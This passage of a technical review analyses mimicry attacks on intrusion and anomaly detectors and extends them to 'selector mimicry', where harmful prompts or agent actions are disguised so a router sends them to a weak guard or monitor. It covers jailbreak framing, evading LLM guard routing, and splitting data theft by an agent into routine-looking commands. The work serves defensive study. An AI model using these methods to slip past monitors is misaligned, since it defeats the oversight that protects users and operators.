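Here *μ* is the average length in training and *σ*² is the variance. If file names averaged 20 characters with a standard deviation of 10, an argument of 220 characters would get a value of 100/40,000, or 0.0025. Padding the argument would make it longer and therefore more suspicious.

On a standard set of recorded attacks from 1999, the detector found all 25 attacks that exploited a certain type of programming error, with 39 false alarms. Forrest's method missed three and raised 208. The new detector judges each call separately, so harmless calls placed around a suspicious one don't change its score. When Mutz and colleagues ran an undisguised exploit against the kind of file server that Wagner and Soto had used, the detector flagged 86 calls, 84 of them because of strange arguments. They argue that padding would have hidden none of these calls, but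 did not test a padded version. They accept that an attacker could also imitate normal arguments, and suggest combining their detector with one that reads sequences, so that the attacker has to deceive both.

Other detectors read return addresses, which show where in a program's code a call came from. Code that an attacker has inserted makes its calls from the wrong place. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004) showed in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* that an attacker can forge these addresses. However, having to carry the forged addresses makes the attack code larger, and some flaws leave room for only a small amount of code.

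*Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to avoid forging the context of each call. The attack hands control back to the original program for each call and then regains it, so that every call comes from the right place. Their tool automatically finds the points in a program that the attack needs, and they used it to exploit three vulnerable programs undetected. In response, *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* (Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi) presents a defence against this attack based on a map of the possible paths through the program's code.

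The break-in was harder to disguise than the rest of an attack. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker could take control without making any unusual calls, which is true of many flaws but not all. Until the attacker has control, the program is reacting to malformed input, and the attacker cannot freely choose its calls. In tests on four vulnerable Linux programs, the break-in alone would have made about 3% to 25% of an attack's runs of calls unfamiliar, even if everything after it had looked normal. More padding afterwards lowers the percentage but does not remove the mismatches. A cluster of mismatches could trigger pH's exponential delays and stop the program before the disguised part of the attack begins.

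Somayaji, who had developed pH, thought the field was paying too much attention to mimicry. In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006), Inoue and Somayaji argue that each extra feature gives a detector more to learn, so it needs more training and raises more false alarms when a program's legitimate use changes. Some researchers avoided false alarms by deriving every path a program's code allows, instead of observing the program in use. But such a detector accepts any attack that misuses existing code, such as a back door already in the program when the model was built.

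Inoue and Somayaji reexamined the attacks in Forrest's original paper and found that an attacker could reasonably have disguised only one of them by mimicry. Most of the others exploited mistakes or dangerous features in the program's own code. Inoue and Somayaji therefore recommend running several simple detectors that observe different things. Their argument is strongest when mimicry is rare. A defender who expects attackers to study the detector has more reason to accept extra false alarms.

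### Hiding in a graph

Newer detectors link events in a provenance graph, a record of what caused what on a computer. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is an event, such as a browser writing a file. The graph can connect a suspicious event to something that happened days earlier, which a window of six calls cannot do.

In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five such detectors, some of which they had to rebuild. All five condense a graph into a numerical summary and compare it with summaries of normal activity. The researchers left the attacks unchanged and added ordinary activity around them, and all of the more than 100 attack samples evaded the detectors.

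The amount of camouflage an attacker needed depended on how each detector summarized the graph. StreamSpot gives every part of the graph equal weight, so the attacker has to add enough harmless activity to outweigh the attack. In one dataset, the attack graphs had about 28,000 edges on average, and the first attacks evaded detection after the attacker added 250,000 harmless edges, which reduced the attack to about a tenth of the graph. Camouflage that matched the proportions of normal activity more closely needed only 40,000 added edges.

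ProvDetector was easier to deceive. It examines only the 20 rarest paths through a graph and raises an alarm if at least three of them look abnormal. Goyal and colleagues exploited this selection by finding a harmless path even rarer than the attack's and inserting it 18 times, so that at most two of the 20 examined paths could come from the attack. This took about 9,000 edges, or 3% of the size of a normal graph.

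Combining detectors made the attack harder to arrange but did not prevent it. Goyal and colleagues first disguised an attack to evade StreamSpot and a third detector, Unicorn, then added the rare paths to evade ProvDetector. The added paths made the attack detectable by StreamSpot and Unicorn again. When they reversed the order, the attack evaded all three detectors.

The attacker did not need perfect knowledge either. In a live test, Goyal and colleagues trained the detectors on a browser visiting two websites. The attacker did not know which sites these were and visited other popular ones. StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector all missed the attack, although some of the attacker's harmless visits appeared among ProvDetector's 20 rarest paths. This weakens an argument in *METANOIA* (2025), a paper on a newer detector, that evasion is difficult because the attacker must understand both the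 detector and the target's normal behaviour. *METANOIA* also repeats a concern that a public dataset of evasive attacks contains only a small part of the original attack activity.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Goyal and colleagues suggested that detectors might resist camouflage if they evaluated individual nodes or edges, because harmless activity elsewhere in the graph would then matter less. Two papers from 2026 support this idea. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* presents a detector that scores each node in three ways and raises an alarm if at least four of seven rules vote for it. Adding 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage edges lowered its overall accuracy score modestly but did not hide the malicious behaviour. This was a mild test, since Goyal and colleagues added 9,000 to 300,000 edges in their main experiments.

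The detector in *ProvAgent* (2026) learns how each type of program behaves, so activity copied from a different program looks more suspicious. Its performance stayed stable on one dataset disguised with Goyal and colleagues' published code.

However, that code was written to deceive detectors that judge whole graphs. *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, by Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, presents an attack on detectors that judge single nodes. For each malicious node, the attack finds a harmless node of the same type in a similar context, preferably one that the detector confidently classifies as harmless, and copies its connections. Copying too many connections can make the malicious node look abnormal again, so choosing a good node to imitate matters more than adding a lot of activity.

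This attack lowered four detectors' detection rates for malicious nodes by an average of 59 percentage points. When the attacker did not know which detector was in use and could not test the disguise, the average reduction was about 38 points. Every detector lost between 73 and 98 points on one group of recordings, but three of the four lost only 6 to 14 points on another. Two of those three were already performing badly before the attack. Flash had found fewer than half of the malicious nodes, and Threatrace had wrongly flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues did not test the two detectors from 2026, so it is unknown how well those resist an attack designed for single nodes.

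Another approach is to learn from successful disguises. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) outlines a preliminary system that creates camouflaged attacks and keeps those that evade the detector. After a human analyst reviews these attacks, the system uses them for further training. The aim is to catch similar disguises in future, so a new kind of disguise might still succeed.

The October 2026 survey *SoK* concludes that neither learned detectors nor hand-written rules have proved inherently robust in published tests. It also distinguishes mimicry from log tampering. In a mimicry attack, the logs are accurate but the detector misclassifies the activity they record, so protecting the logs does not help.

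In 2002, Wagner and Soto recommended that every proposal for a new detector include an analysis of evasion. The practice is still not universal. *DeepChronos* (November 2026), a paper on detecting attacks that unfold in several steps, acknowledges that attackers could delay, reorder or omit steps, but excludes such attackers from its evaluation.

### Closeness to benign samples

The sets *A* and *M* suit a detector that gives a yes-or-no answer about a sequence. Many learned classifiers instead give a score to a list of numbers, such as how often certain keywords occur in a document. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, described mimicry against such classifiers as an optimization problem. The attacker starts from a harmful input *x*<sup>0</sup> and looks for an altered version *x* that solves

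$$\min_x \; \hat{g}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The first term, *ĝ(x)*, is the attacker's estimate of the classifier's score, which is positive for inputs classified as harmful. Lowering it moves the input towards being classified as harmless. The estimate may come from the real classifier or from a substitute the attacker trained.

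The second term favors inputs close to the attacker's *n* known benign samples, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*. The kernel *k* is largest when *x* coincides with a sample and shrinks with distance, and *h* controls how quickly it shrinks. Its average over the samples estimates how densely benign inputs occur around *x*. The weight *λ* determines how much this density counts, and setting it to 0 removes the term.

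The condition on the right limits the distance *d* between the altered input and the original. It replaces *M*, since an input that changes too much may no longer do the harm. This is only a rough substitute, because a small change can also break an attack. So when Biggio and colleagues applied the method to malicious PDF files, they let the attacker add keywords but not remove any.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between two disguises. The first has an estimated score of −1.0 and a benign density of 0.1, and the second a score of −0.8 and a density of 0.6. With *λ* = 0, the first is better. With *λ* = 1, subtracting the densities gives totals of −1.1 and −1.4, so the attacker chooses the second, although the classifier's score indicates less strongly that it is harmless.

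Biggio and colleagues added the density term because an attacker who only lowers the score can end up in a region with almost no real data, where the estimated score is unreliable and further small changes may stop lowering it. In one experiment, they altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier took it for a 7. The score fell more slowly with the density term, but the image came to look like a mixture of the two digits, whereas without the term it did not resemble a 7. An input altered with the density term also tends to have benign nearest neighbours, which are what a look-up selector examines. If the limit on changes is tight, however, a large *λ* can cause most of the allowed changes to go towards resembling benign samples, leaving the input on the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

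## Why an attack that looks routine gets the weak check

Wagner and Soto's condition for mimicry is that the detector accepts some harmful input. This assumes that the same detector examines every input. A defense with a selector runs different checks on different inputs, so an attacker can look for a harmful input that gets few checks.

### What a system with routes accepts

Let *S<sub>r</sub>* be the set of inputs that the selector assigns to route *r*, and *A<sub>r</sub>* the set of inputs that every check on that route would pass. An input gets through if it passes the checks on its own route, so the system as a whole accepts

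$$A_{\text{system}} = \bigcup_r \left(S_r \cap A_r\right)$$

Suppose a chat service has a small filter and a large reviewing model. The easy route runs only the filter, the hard route runs both, and a flag from either check blocks the message. The table shows the result for five harmful messages, and what the result would be if every message went through both checks.

| Message | Route | Small filter | Large model | Result with routes | Result with both checks |
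|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hard | flags | flags | blocked | blocked |
| 2 | hard | passes | flags | blocked | blocked |
| 3 | easy | flags | would flag | blocked | blocked |
| 4 | easy | passes | would flag | accepted | blocked |
| 5 | easy | passes | would pass | accepted | accepted |

When a single flag is enough to block an input, a system that runs only the checks on a chosen route accepts everything the full pool of checks would accept, because an input that passes every check also passes those on its route. The system can also accept inputs that the full pool would block, as message 4 shows. The two accept the same inputs only if the skipped checks would never flag anything the route lets through. An ideal selector would achieve this, but a system with a real one usually accepts more than the full pool.

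Skipping checks can help if the alternative is to let all of them vote. In the earlier example with seven neighbours, overall local accuracy selected check B, which correctly flagged the message. A vote of all three checks would have passed it by two to one, because the other two were wrong.

Now let *e* be the easy route and *M* the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's goal. Selector mimicry is an attack in which someone alters a harmful input so that it falls in

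$$M \cap S_e \cap A_e$$

An attack of this kind succeeds when the altered input still does the harm, the selector gives it the easy route, and the weak check passes it. Message 3 got the easy route, but the attack failed. Messages 4 and 5 both meet the conditions if an attacker disguised them to look easy. Selection caused the loss only for message 4, because the large model would have stopped that message but not message 5.

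### The easiest-looking attacks are the hardest

The first worked example uses DESlib's optional switch, which skips the ensemble when an input's neighbours mostly agree. The selector finds the seven nearest neighbours of a harmful message. The table gives the message's true hardness, the estimate available at run time, and the result with a threshold of 0.3.

| Harmful neighbours | True hardness | Run-time estimate | What decides | Verdict |
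|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0 | neighbours' vote | passes |
| 1 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.14 | neighbours' vote | passes |
| 2 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.29 | neighbours' vote | passes |
| 3 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.43 | ensemble | depends on the ensemble |
| 4 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.43 | ensemble | depends on the ensemble |
| 5 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.29 | neighbours' vote | flagged |
| 6 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.14 | neighbours' vote | flagged |
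| 7 | 0 | 0 | neighbours' vote | flagged |

The estimate equals the true hardness when most of the neighbours are harmful. But when most are harmless, each additional harmless neighbour makes the message look easier to classify while making it harder to classify correctly.

When an attack has two or fewer harmful neighbours, the switch skips the ensemble. The vote is certain to be wrong in these cases, so only the ensemble could have helped.

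An imperfect disguise can also work. If a message has three harmful neighbours, the attacker needs to replace only one with a harmless neighbour to move the message from the ensemble to a vote that will pass it.

### A filter that allows everything gets full marks

The second worked example concerns local competence. Suppose the region of competence contains *b* harmless and *h* harmful neighbours. A check with false alarm rate *f* and detection rate *d* has an expected local accuracy of

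$$\frac{b\,(1-f) + h\,d}{b+h}$$

If none of the neighbours are harmful, *h* is 0 and accuracy is 1 − *f*, which does not depend on the detection rate and so cannot be used to estimate it.

A check that allows everything raises no false alarms, so it always scores 7/7 on seven harmless neighbours. A good detector with a 5% false alarm rate gets all seven right about 70% of the time (0.95<sup>7</sup>) if its errors are independent. The other 30% of the time, it ranks below the check that allows everything. When the two tie, a selector designed to save computation would probably choose the one that allows everything, which needs less.

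A larger region makes this worse. With 20 harmless neighbours, the good detector makes at least one error 64% of the time.

A single harmful neighbour changes the ranking. Suppose the good detector catches 90% of attacks, and one of the seven neighbours is harmful. The check that allows everything now scores 6/7. The good detector beats that score 66% of the time, ties it 28% and falls below it 6%.

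This failure is known in dynamic selection even with ordinary data. In *FIRE-DES++*, Cruz, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) give the example of a test point whose four nearest neighbours all belong to the other class. One classifier labels all four neighbours correctly because it gives that whole area the same label. The overall local accuracy method selects this classifier over two others that label three and two neighbours correctly, and the selected classifier mislabels the test point. Cruz and colleagues consider this very likely when there is little data or one class is rare.

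FIRE-DES, an earlier version of the method, discards any classifier that can't correctly label at least one neighbour from each class. This would remove a filter that allows everything, but the rule applies only when the region contains both classes. It therefore gives no protection when an attacker's input lands in a region with only harmless examples.

Another selection rule, local class accuracy, makes the problem worse. It scores a classifier only on the neighbours that it labelled the same way as the new input (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2018, *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning*). A detector that flags the new message is therefore scored only on neighbours that it also flagged. If all the neighbours are harmless, those flags are all false alarms, so the detector scores zero if it flagged any neighbours and has no record if it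 flagged none. The filter that allows everything still scores 100%.

### Three premises

Both examples begin with a harmful message already among harmless neighbours. For an attacker to get a message there and then past the weak check, three things have to be true:

1. The attacker can change the features that determine similarity without losing the harm.
2. The weak check misses the harm that remains.
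3. The reference set contains few or no attacks like this one, partly because weak checks helped to label it.

If they all hold, the message lands among harmless examples, gets the easy route and passes. None of them holds in every case, so an attack on a look-up selector can fail at any of them.

### Can the look change while the harm stays?

Attackers on computer systems often have this freedom, since they can pad an attack with calls that do nothing. For prompts, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, separate the goal of a request from its framing. They model a language model as complying when

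$$\omega(F)^{\mathsf{T}}\,(r_T - b_T) > U$$

Here *T* is the task that the goal specifies, *r<sub>T</sub>* lists the rewards for doing it, and *b<sub>T</sub>* lists the penalties. The framing *F* determines the weights *ω(F)* on these rewards and penalties, and *U* is a learned threshold.

For example, suppose a task has a net value of +2 for helpfulness and −5 for safety, and the threshold is 0. If the task is requested plainly, each value gets a weight of 0.5, and the total is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the model refuses. Framing the same task as fiction changes the weights to 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. The total is then 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so the model complies.

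The formula describes why a model answers, not how a selector routes prompts. But a selector that compares whole prompts is also affected by both goal and framing, so reframing a request can move it into a different neighbourhood of similar prompts.

How closely a harmful request can resemble a harmless one is less clear. Farzam and colleagues point out that not every goal fits every framing. A request for the synthesis of a nerve agent can become a scene in a novel, but it can't become a question about tax returns and still get the synthesis. Some harmful requests may therefore be impossible to disguise as certain kinds of harmless input. The framing can also reveal the attack. Farzam and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's activations to identify unusual framings, and it improved detection on several families of models. An attacker who copies a common framing would presumably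 be harder to catch this way than one who invents an elaborate story.

The strongest objection is that disguise costs the attacker capability. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They measured the share of the model's original accuracy that was lost:

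$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

For one attack, the tax reached 92% on mathematics, so the attacker usually got a wrong answer. Other attacks bypassed the refusals just as well with almost no tax.

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed the most thinking. Accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions of recall, and jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more.

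The objection remains stronger for long tasks. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small reasoning errors may compound across steps, though they did not test this.

Neither study measured how much looking routine to a selector weakens an attack. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which hardly resemble ordinary traffic. Imitating a routine request might weaken an attack less than a cipher does, because the model has nothing to decode, or more, because the attacker has to leave out details that the model needs.

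### Does the weak check miss what remains?

Developers can train a weak check to ignore the disguise. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts, both with and without jailbreak templates. The presence of a template therefore doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful, and the probe has to rely on the underlying request. An attacker who fools the selector into choosing a check like this may gain nothing, as with message 3 in the first table. However, the training covers only the templates that the designers included, so the probe needs separate testing against new families of disguises and against prompts optimized to fool it.

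The premise is most plausible when the selector and the weak check depend on the same features. SafeRoute's router takes as input the small guard's internal representation of a prompt. A disguise that removes the signs of harm from that representation will tend to mislead both the router and the guard.

Even separately designed detectors often share weaknesses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that altered images made to fool one detector often fooled others too. This supports the premise, but it also means that selection is not always to blame. If the disguise also fools the strong check, as with message 5, running every check would not have stopped the attack. Selector mimicry does the most damage when the strong check catches what the weak one misses.

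### Why the reference set lacks these attacks

Attacks are scarce in most security data. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025) reviews 35 papers that developed security classifiers, 20 of which reported limited or biased training data. Reliable labels are scarce too. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because a defender needs labelled attacks to build a detector, but needs a detector to find the attacks.

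The checks affect which labels exist. A service that sends flagged messages to human reviewers learns whether those messages were harmful, but little about the ones that no check flagged. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use the term "selective labels" for data in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases.

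Medical researchers have quantified this effect, which they call verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that it makes a test look more sensitive than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer, but only some then have a biopsy, which gives the true answer.

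| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if one in eight of all patients with normal scans has cancer, the scan caught only about 67 of 117, or 57%. With the same numbers, a small filter whose results are checked by human review would seem to miss 9% of attacks but actually miss 43%.

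A defender can make the same correction, but the result depends heavily on the few misses that someone happened to find. If the biopsies had found two cancers among the patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%. With one, it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%.

Missed attacks do further damage if the reference set stores them as harmless. Suppose two of the seven neighbours are attacks that the small filter passed and nobody reviewed. The filter still scores 7/7, while a good detector that correctly flags both attacks is marked wrong on each. With the same rates as before, the detector's expected score falls from 0.95 to 0.71, and it would fall further if the detector caught these attacks more often.

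*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against this premise. They collected ten months of harmless requests and jailbreaks from 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Without updates, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Training on labels from an imperfect check therefore doesn't always preserve its blind spots.

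Retraining worked because these jailbreaks changed slowly, so a new version usually resembled one that the detector already caught. Piet and colleagues report that the method fails on completely new attacks. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design their prompts to avoid it, whereas selector mimicry is designed to make the defense choose a weaker check.

A defender can also write disguised attacks and add them to the reference set. One harmful neighbor was enough to make the defense favor the good detector in the worked example. But each added attack helps only with inputs near it, and the attacker can look for a region that has no such examples.

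### Failures that resemble selector mimicry

An attacker who evades a single detector changes the verdict of a check that runs, while selector mimicry also changes which checks run. After an attack succeeds, a defender can run the skipped checks on the input that got through. If any of them flags it, selection contributed to the miss.

Poisoning changes the stored data instead of the new input. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors trained on labels from antivirus products. The attacker alters files so that these products mislabel them, and developers then train the detector on the wrong labels. The trained detector passes the original malware without any disguise. Selector mimicry instead disguises each attack and leaves the reference set unchanged.

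A disguised attack that evades a detector can also corrupt its training data if the system stores the attack as harmless. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of malware detectors, therefore tests evasion and corruption of training data separately. In one setting the altered samples never enter retraining, and in another they replace the originals in the detector's training data.

A selector can also fail with no attacker present. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied how well past data identify the safest language model for new requests. They chose the model with the least harmful output on training data, then compared it with the model that proved least harmful on the test data. When both sets came from the same categories of harm, the chosen model's rate of harmful output was 0.3 to 3 percentage points higher. When the test requests came from new categories, it was 4.5 to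 11.3 points higher, even though nobody had disguised the requests. Fresh data from the new categories would help here, but an attacker can respond to fresh data by changing the disguise.

Some attacks increase the computation used on an input. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that choose which language model answers a question. It distinguishes cost escalation, which sends simple questions to an expensive model, from quality hijacking, which sends difficult questions to a weak one. Cost escalation wastes money but doesn't let anything harmful through.

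Their third category, safety bypass, is the closest to selector mimicry. The attacker adds text to a harmful question so that the router sends it to a model that is less likely to refuse. The difference is that the router chooses which model answers the question, not which checks examine it. Zhang and colleagues generally found it easier to push questions towards the strong model than towards the weak one, and suggest that added text tends to make a question look more complex. If selectors of checks behave similarly, poorly chosen text meant to disguise an attack could send it to the strong check instead.

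### A harmful task in harmless-looking steps

Suppose someone uses an AI agent to steal a company's customer records. The agent finds the database, exports a table, compresses the file, creates a shared folder and copies the file there. Employees do each of these things every day, so the selector sends every command to the weak check.

If each command is a separate input, none of the five is harmful on its own, and the definition doesn't apply. Running every check on every command wouldn't help if each check reads only one command at a time. The defense fails because its pool has no check that could recognise the theft.

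The answer changes if the pool includes a reviewing model that reads whole sessions, because that model might flag the harmful session. If the attacker divided the task so that each command would look easy, and the selector therefore never calls the reviewing model, this is selector mimicry. The session belongs to *M*, it stays on the easy route throughout, and the weak check passes every part of it.

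Wagner and Soto describe a different kind of split, in which a hijacked program starts a copy of itself and divides the attack between the two processes. Most detectors would monitor these processes separately. In the paper's example, one process overwrites the password file while the other plants a back door. Each half is harmful by itself, so the definition applies to each half.

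## How much detection is lost, and to which adversaries

Airports in the early 2000s used the same kind of defense. Staff could not search every passenger thoroughly, so they used a computer profile to choose which ones to search that way. Two pairs of researchers worked out what happens when an attacker can look like a low-risk passenger, and their mathematics applies to any defense with a weak check, a strong check and a selector.

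### Profiling against random search

The United States deployed its Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) in 1999. Every passenger walked through a metal detector, which was the weak check. CAPS scored each passenger's records against a secret profile of past terrorists and flagged the highest-scoring 3% to 8% on each flight, plus a few people at random. By 2002, a flag could lead to questioning, a search of hand luggage or a body search.

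Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that using a secret profile to choose which passengers to search made airports less secure than random searches would. Passengers could tell whether the profile had flagged them because they noticed when their bags were searched. Charles Simonyi, Microsoft's chief architect, said that repeated searches made him realise his airline had marked him for special treatment. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, to learn which of them the profile did not flag. The group would need only one such member, even if the profile flagged most of the others.

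Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two airports that can each search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One picks all 8% at random. The other searches the 6% with the highest scores and another 2% at random. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and that the metal detector alone catches 25%. The airport with random searches then catches

$$0.08 \times 0.75 + 0.92 \times 0.25 = 0.29$$

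of attackers. If the profile never flags the member whom the group sends, only the random searches are left at the other airport, and it catches

$$0.02 \times 0.75 + 0.98 \times 0.25 = 0.26$$

Profiling beats random search if the profile flags the attacker more than 6% of the time, and does worse below that rate.

One unflagged flight doesn't prove that a member will go unflagged on the attack, because the score needed for a flag depends on who else is on the plane. To find how many test flights a group would need, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of flights, under several assumptions about how well the scores separate terrorists from other people. Profiling became worse than random search once the group required about four unflagged flights, and after six the profile contributed nothing. A more accurate profile hardly changed these numbers, although it would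 force the group to try more members before one passed.

The argument is sound on its assumptions, but three percentage points is a small loss. Random search is a weak baseline, because searching 8% of passengers at random adds only four points to what the metal detector catches. The loss is larger when compared with a profile that works. If the profile flagged 60% of terrorists, the second airport would catch 56% of them. A group that gets its attacker past the profile lowers that rate by 30 points, and switching to random search would recover three.

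### The formula

Four years later, Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a model that covers both the supporters' and the critics' view of profiling. It has four quantities that determine how often the defense stops an attack:

- *C* is the chance that the selector flags the attack;
- *r* is the chance that a random draw escalates an input that the selector did not flag;
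- *p*<sub>1</sub> is the detection rate of the weak check;
- *p*<sub>2</sub> is the detection rate of the strong route, which at an airport includes the metal detector as well as the search.

An attack reaches the strong check in one of two ways. The selector flags it, with probability *C*, or the selector misses it and the random draw picks it, with probability (1 − *C*)*r*. Call the sum of the two *s*. The defense catches a share *p*<sub>2</sub> of the attacks that reach the strong check and a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of the rest, so the overall detection rate *Q* is

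$$Q = s\,p_2 + (1-s)\,p_1 = p_1 + s\,(p_2 - p_1)$$

Writing out *s* gives

$$Q = p_1 + \bigl(C + (1-C)\,r\bigr)(p_2 - p_1)$$

The weak check sets a floor, and the strong check adds to it only for the attacks that get there.

Suppose a company monitors an AI agent with a weak check that catches 30% of harmful actions and a strong one that catches 90%. The selector flags 80% of harmful actions for the strong check (*C* = 0.8), and the company sends a random 2% of the remaining actions there as well. In total, 80.4% of harmful actions reach the strong check, so the overall detection rate *Q* is 0.3 + 0.804 × 0.6, or 0.78. If mimicry drives *C* to 0, only the random 2% reach the strong check, and *Q* falls to 0.31. The miss rate rises from 22% to 69%, although both checks work as well as before.

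The company could respond by escalating more actions at random or by improving the weak check:

| Monitor | *Q* when the selector works (*C* = 0.8) | *Q* when mimicry succeeds (*C* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Random escalation raised to *r* = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Weak check improved to *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

When the selector fails, a better weak check helps far more than random escalation. To reach 0.61 by random escalation alone, the company would have to send about half of all actions to the strong check, which would defeat the purpose of the selector. But the formula leaves out the cost of both changes, and doubling a weak check's detection rate may be expensive or impossible.

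A test on ordinary attacks would hardly distinguish the three monitors. Their scores differ by at most six points in the middle column, but by up to 30 in the last.

### What determines the loss

Subtracting the value of *Q* at *C* = 0 from its value before the attack gives the detection lost to a perfect disguise:

$$\text{loss} = C\,(1-r)\,(p_2 - p_1)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.6, or 0.47. The loss grows with *C*, so a company that relies on a very good selector loses the most detection when an attacker deceives the selector. A partial disguise causes a proportionally smaller loss. Each ten points that an attacker takes off *C* reduces detection by about six points.

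The loss also depends on how much more the thorough check catches than the basic one. Martonosi and Barnett point out that if *p*<sub>1</sub> is close to *p*<sub>2</sub>, the selector hardly matters, since the thorough search catches little that the basic one misses. On September 11, 2001, CAPS flagged six of the 19 hijackers and staff picked out three more because of their travel documents, but the extra screening did not include a search for box cutters, and airport security stopped none of the hijackers. With one pair of guard models in the SafeRoute experiments, the large guard caught slightly fewer harmful inputs than the small one, so an attacker would have gained nothing by avoiding it.

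The formula also gives a general version of the 6% rule. Suppose the selector flags a share *f* of harmless inputs, and another defense runs the same number of strong checks at random. Selection catches more attacks than random checking if and only if *C* is greater than *f*, meaning the selector flags attacks more often than harmless inputs. If *f* is 5% in the example, random selection with the same budget would give a *Q* of 0.34. The selector is therefore 44 points better than random selection when it works and three points worse when mimicry succeeds completely. On average, it catches more attacks than random selection unless about 94% or more of attackers mimic harmless inputs perfectly. However, this average is misleading if the few attackers who succeed are also the ones who can do the most harm.

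Two of the model's simplifications may make the loss look smaller than it is. The first is the assumption that a disguise leaves *p*<sub>1</sub> unchanged. If the disguise also lowers the weak check's detection rate from 30% to 10%, *Q* falls to 0.12 instead of 0.31. The second is the assumption that the weak check can stop an attack by itself. In a staged system such as Anthropic's, a low first score lets the answer out, so *p*<sub>1</sub> is effectively 0 for everything the first stage does not escalate. With the other numbers unchanged, *Q* would fall from 0.72 to 0.02, and only the language model's own refusal or a safeguard outside the monitor could still prevent the harm.

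Martonosi and Barnett did not know the true values for airports either. They guessed *C* = 0.5, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 and no random searches, which gives a *Q* of 0.35. With these numbers, raising the detection rate of the basic screening by five points also raises *Q* by five points, as long as the thorough search includes the basic one and so improves equally. To get the same gain from the profile alone, the airport would have to raise *C* by almost 17 points.

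Chakrabarti and Strauss also wanted better basic screening. In their example, raising its detection rate from 25% to 40% raises overall detection at the airport with random searches from 29% to 43%. They cite the arrest of Ahmed Ressam, who drove off a ferry into Washington State in December 1999 with explosives in the boot of his car. His false name had passed a background check, but a customs officer, Diana Dean, noticed his nervousness during the routine questions and ordered a full search. The routine questions were both the weak check and the selector, and they worked because Ressam could not change his manner as easily as his name.

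### Probing can deter

An attacker who tests a defense may learn that an attack is unlikely to succeed. Martonosi and Barnett used this point against the pessimists. They gave each attacker a deterrence threshold *T*, the lowest chance of success at which the attacker would still go ahead.

In their example, a lone terrorist faces basic screening that catches 20% of attacks and a thorough search that catches 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him, there are no random searches, and he wants at least a 25% chance of success. If he attacks without a test flight, he succeeds with probability

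$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.41$$

This is above his threshold, so he goes ahead. If he takes a test flight first, the profile has a 60% chance of flagging him. If it does, he gives up, because he knows an attack would succeed only 15% of the time. If it doesn't, he attacks with an 80% chance of success. His overall chance is 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%, so the test flight has made a successful attack less likely.

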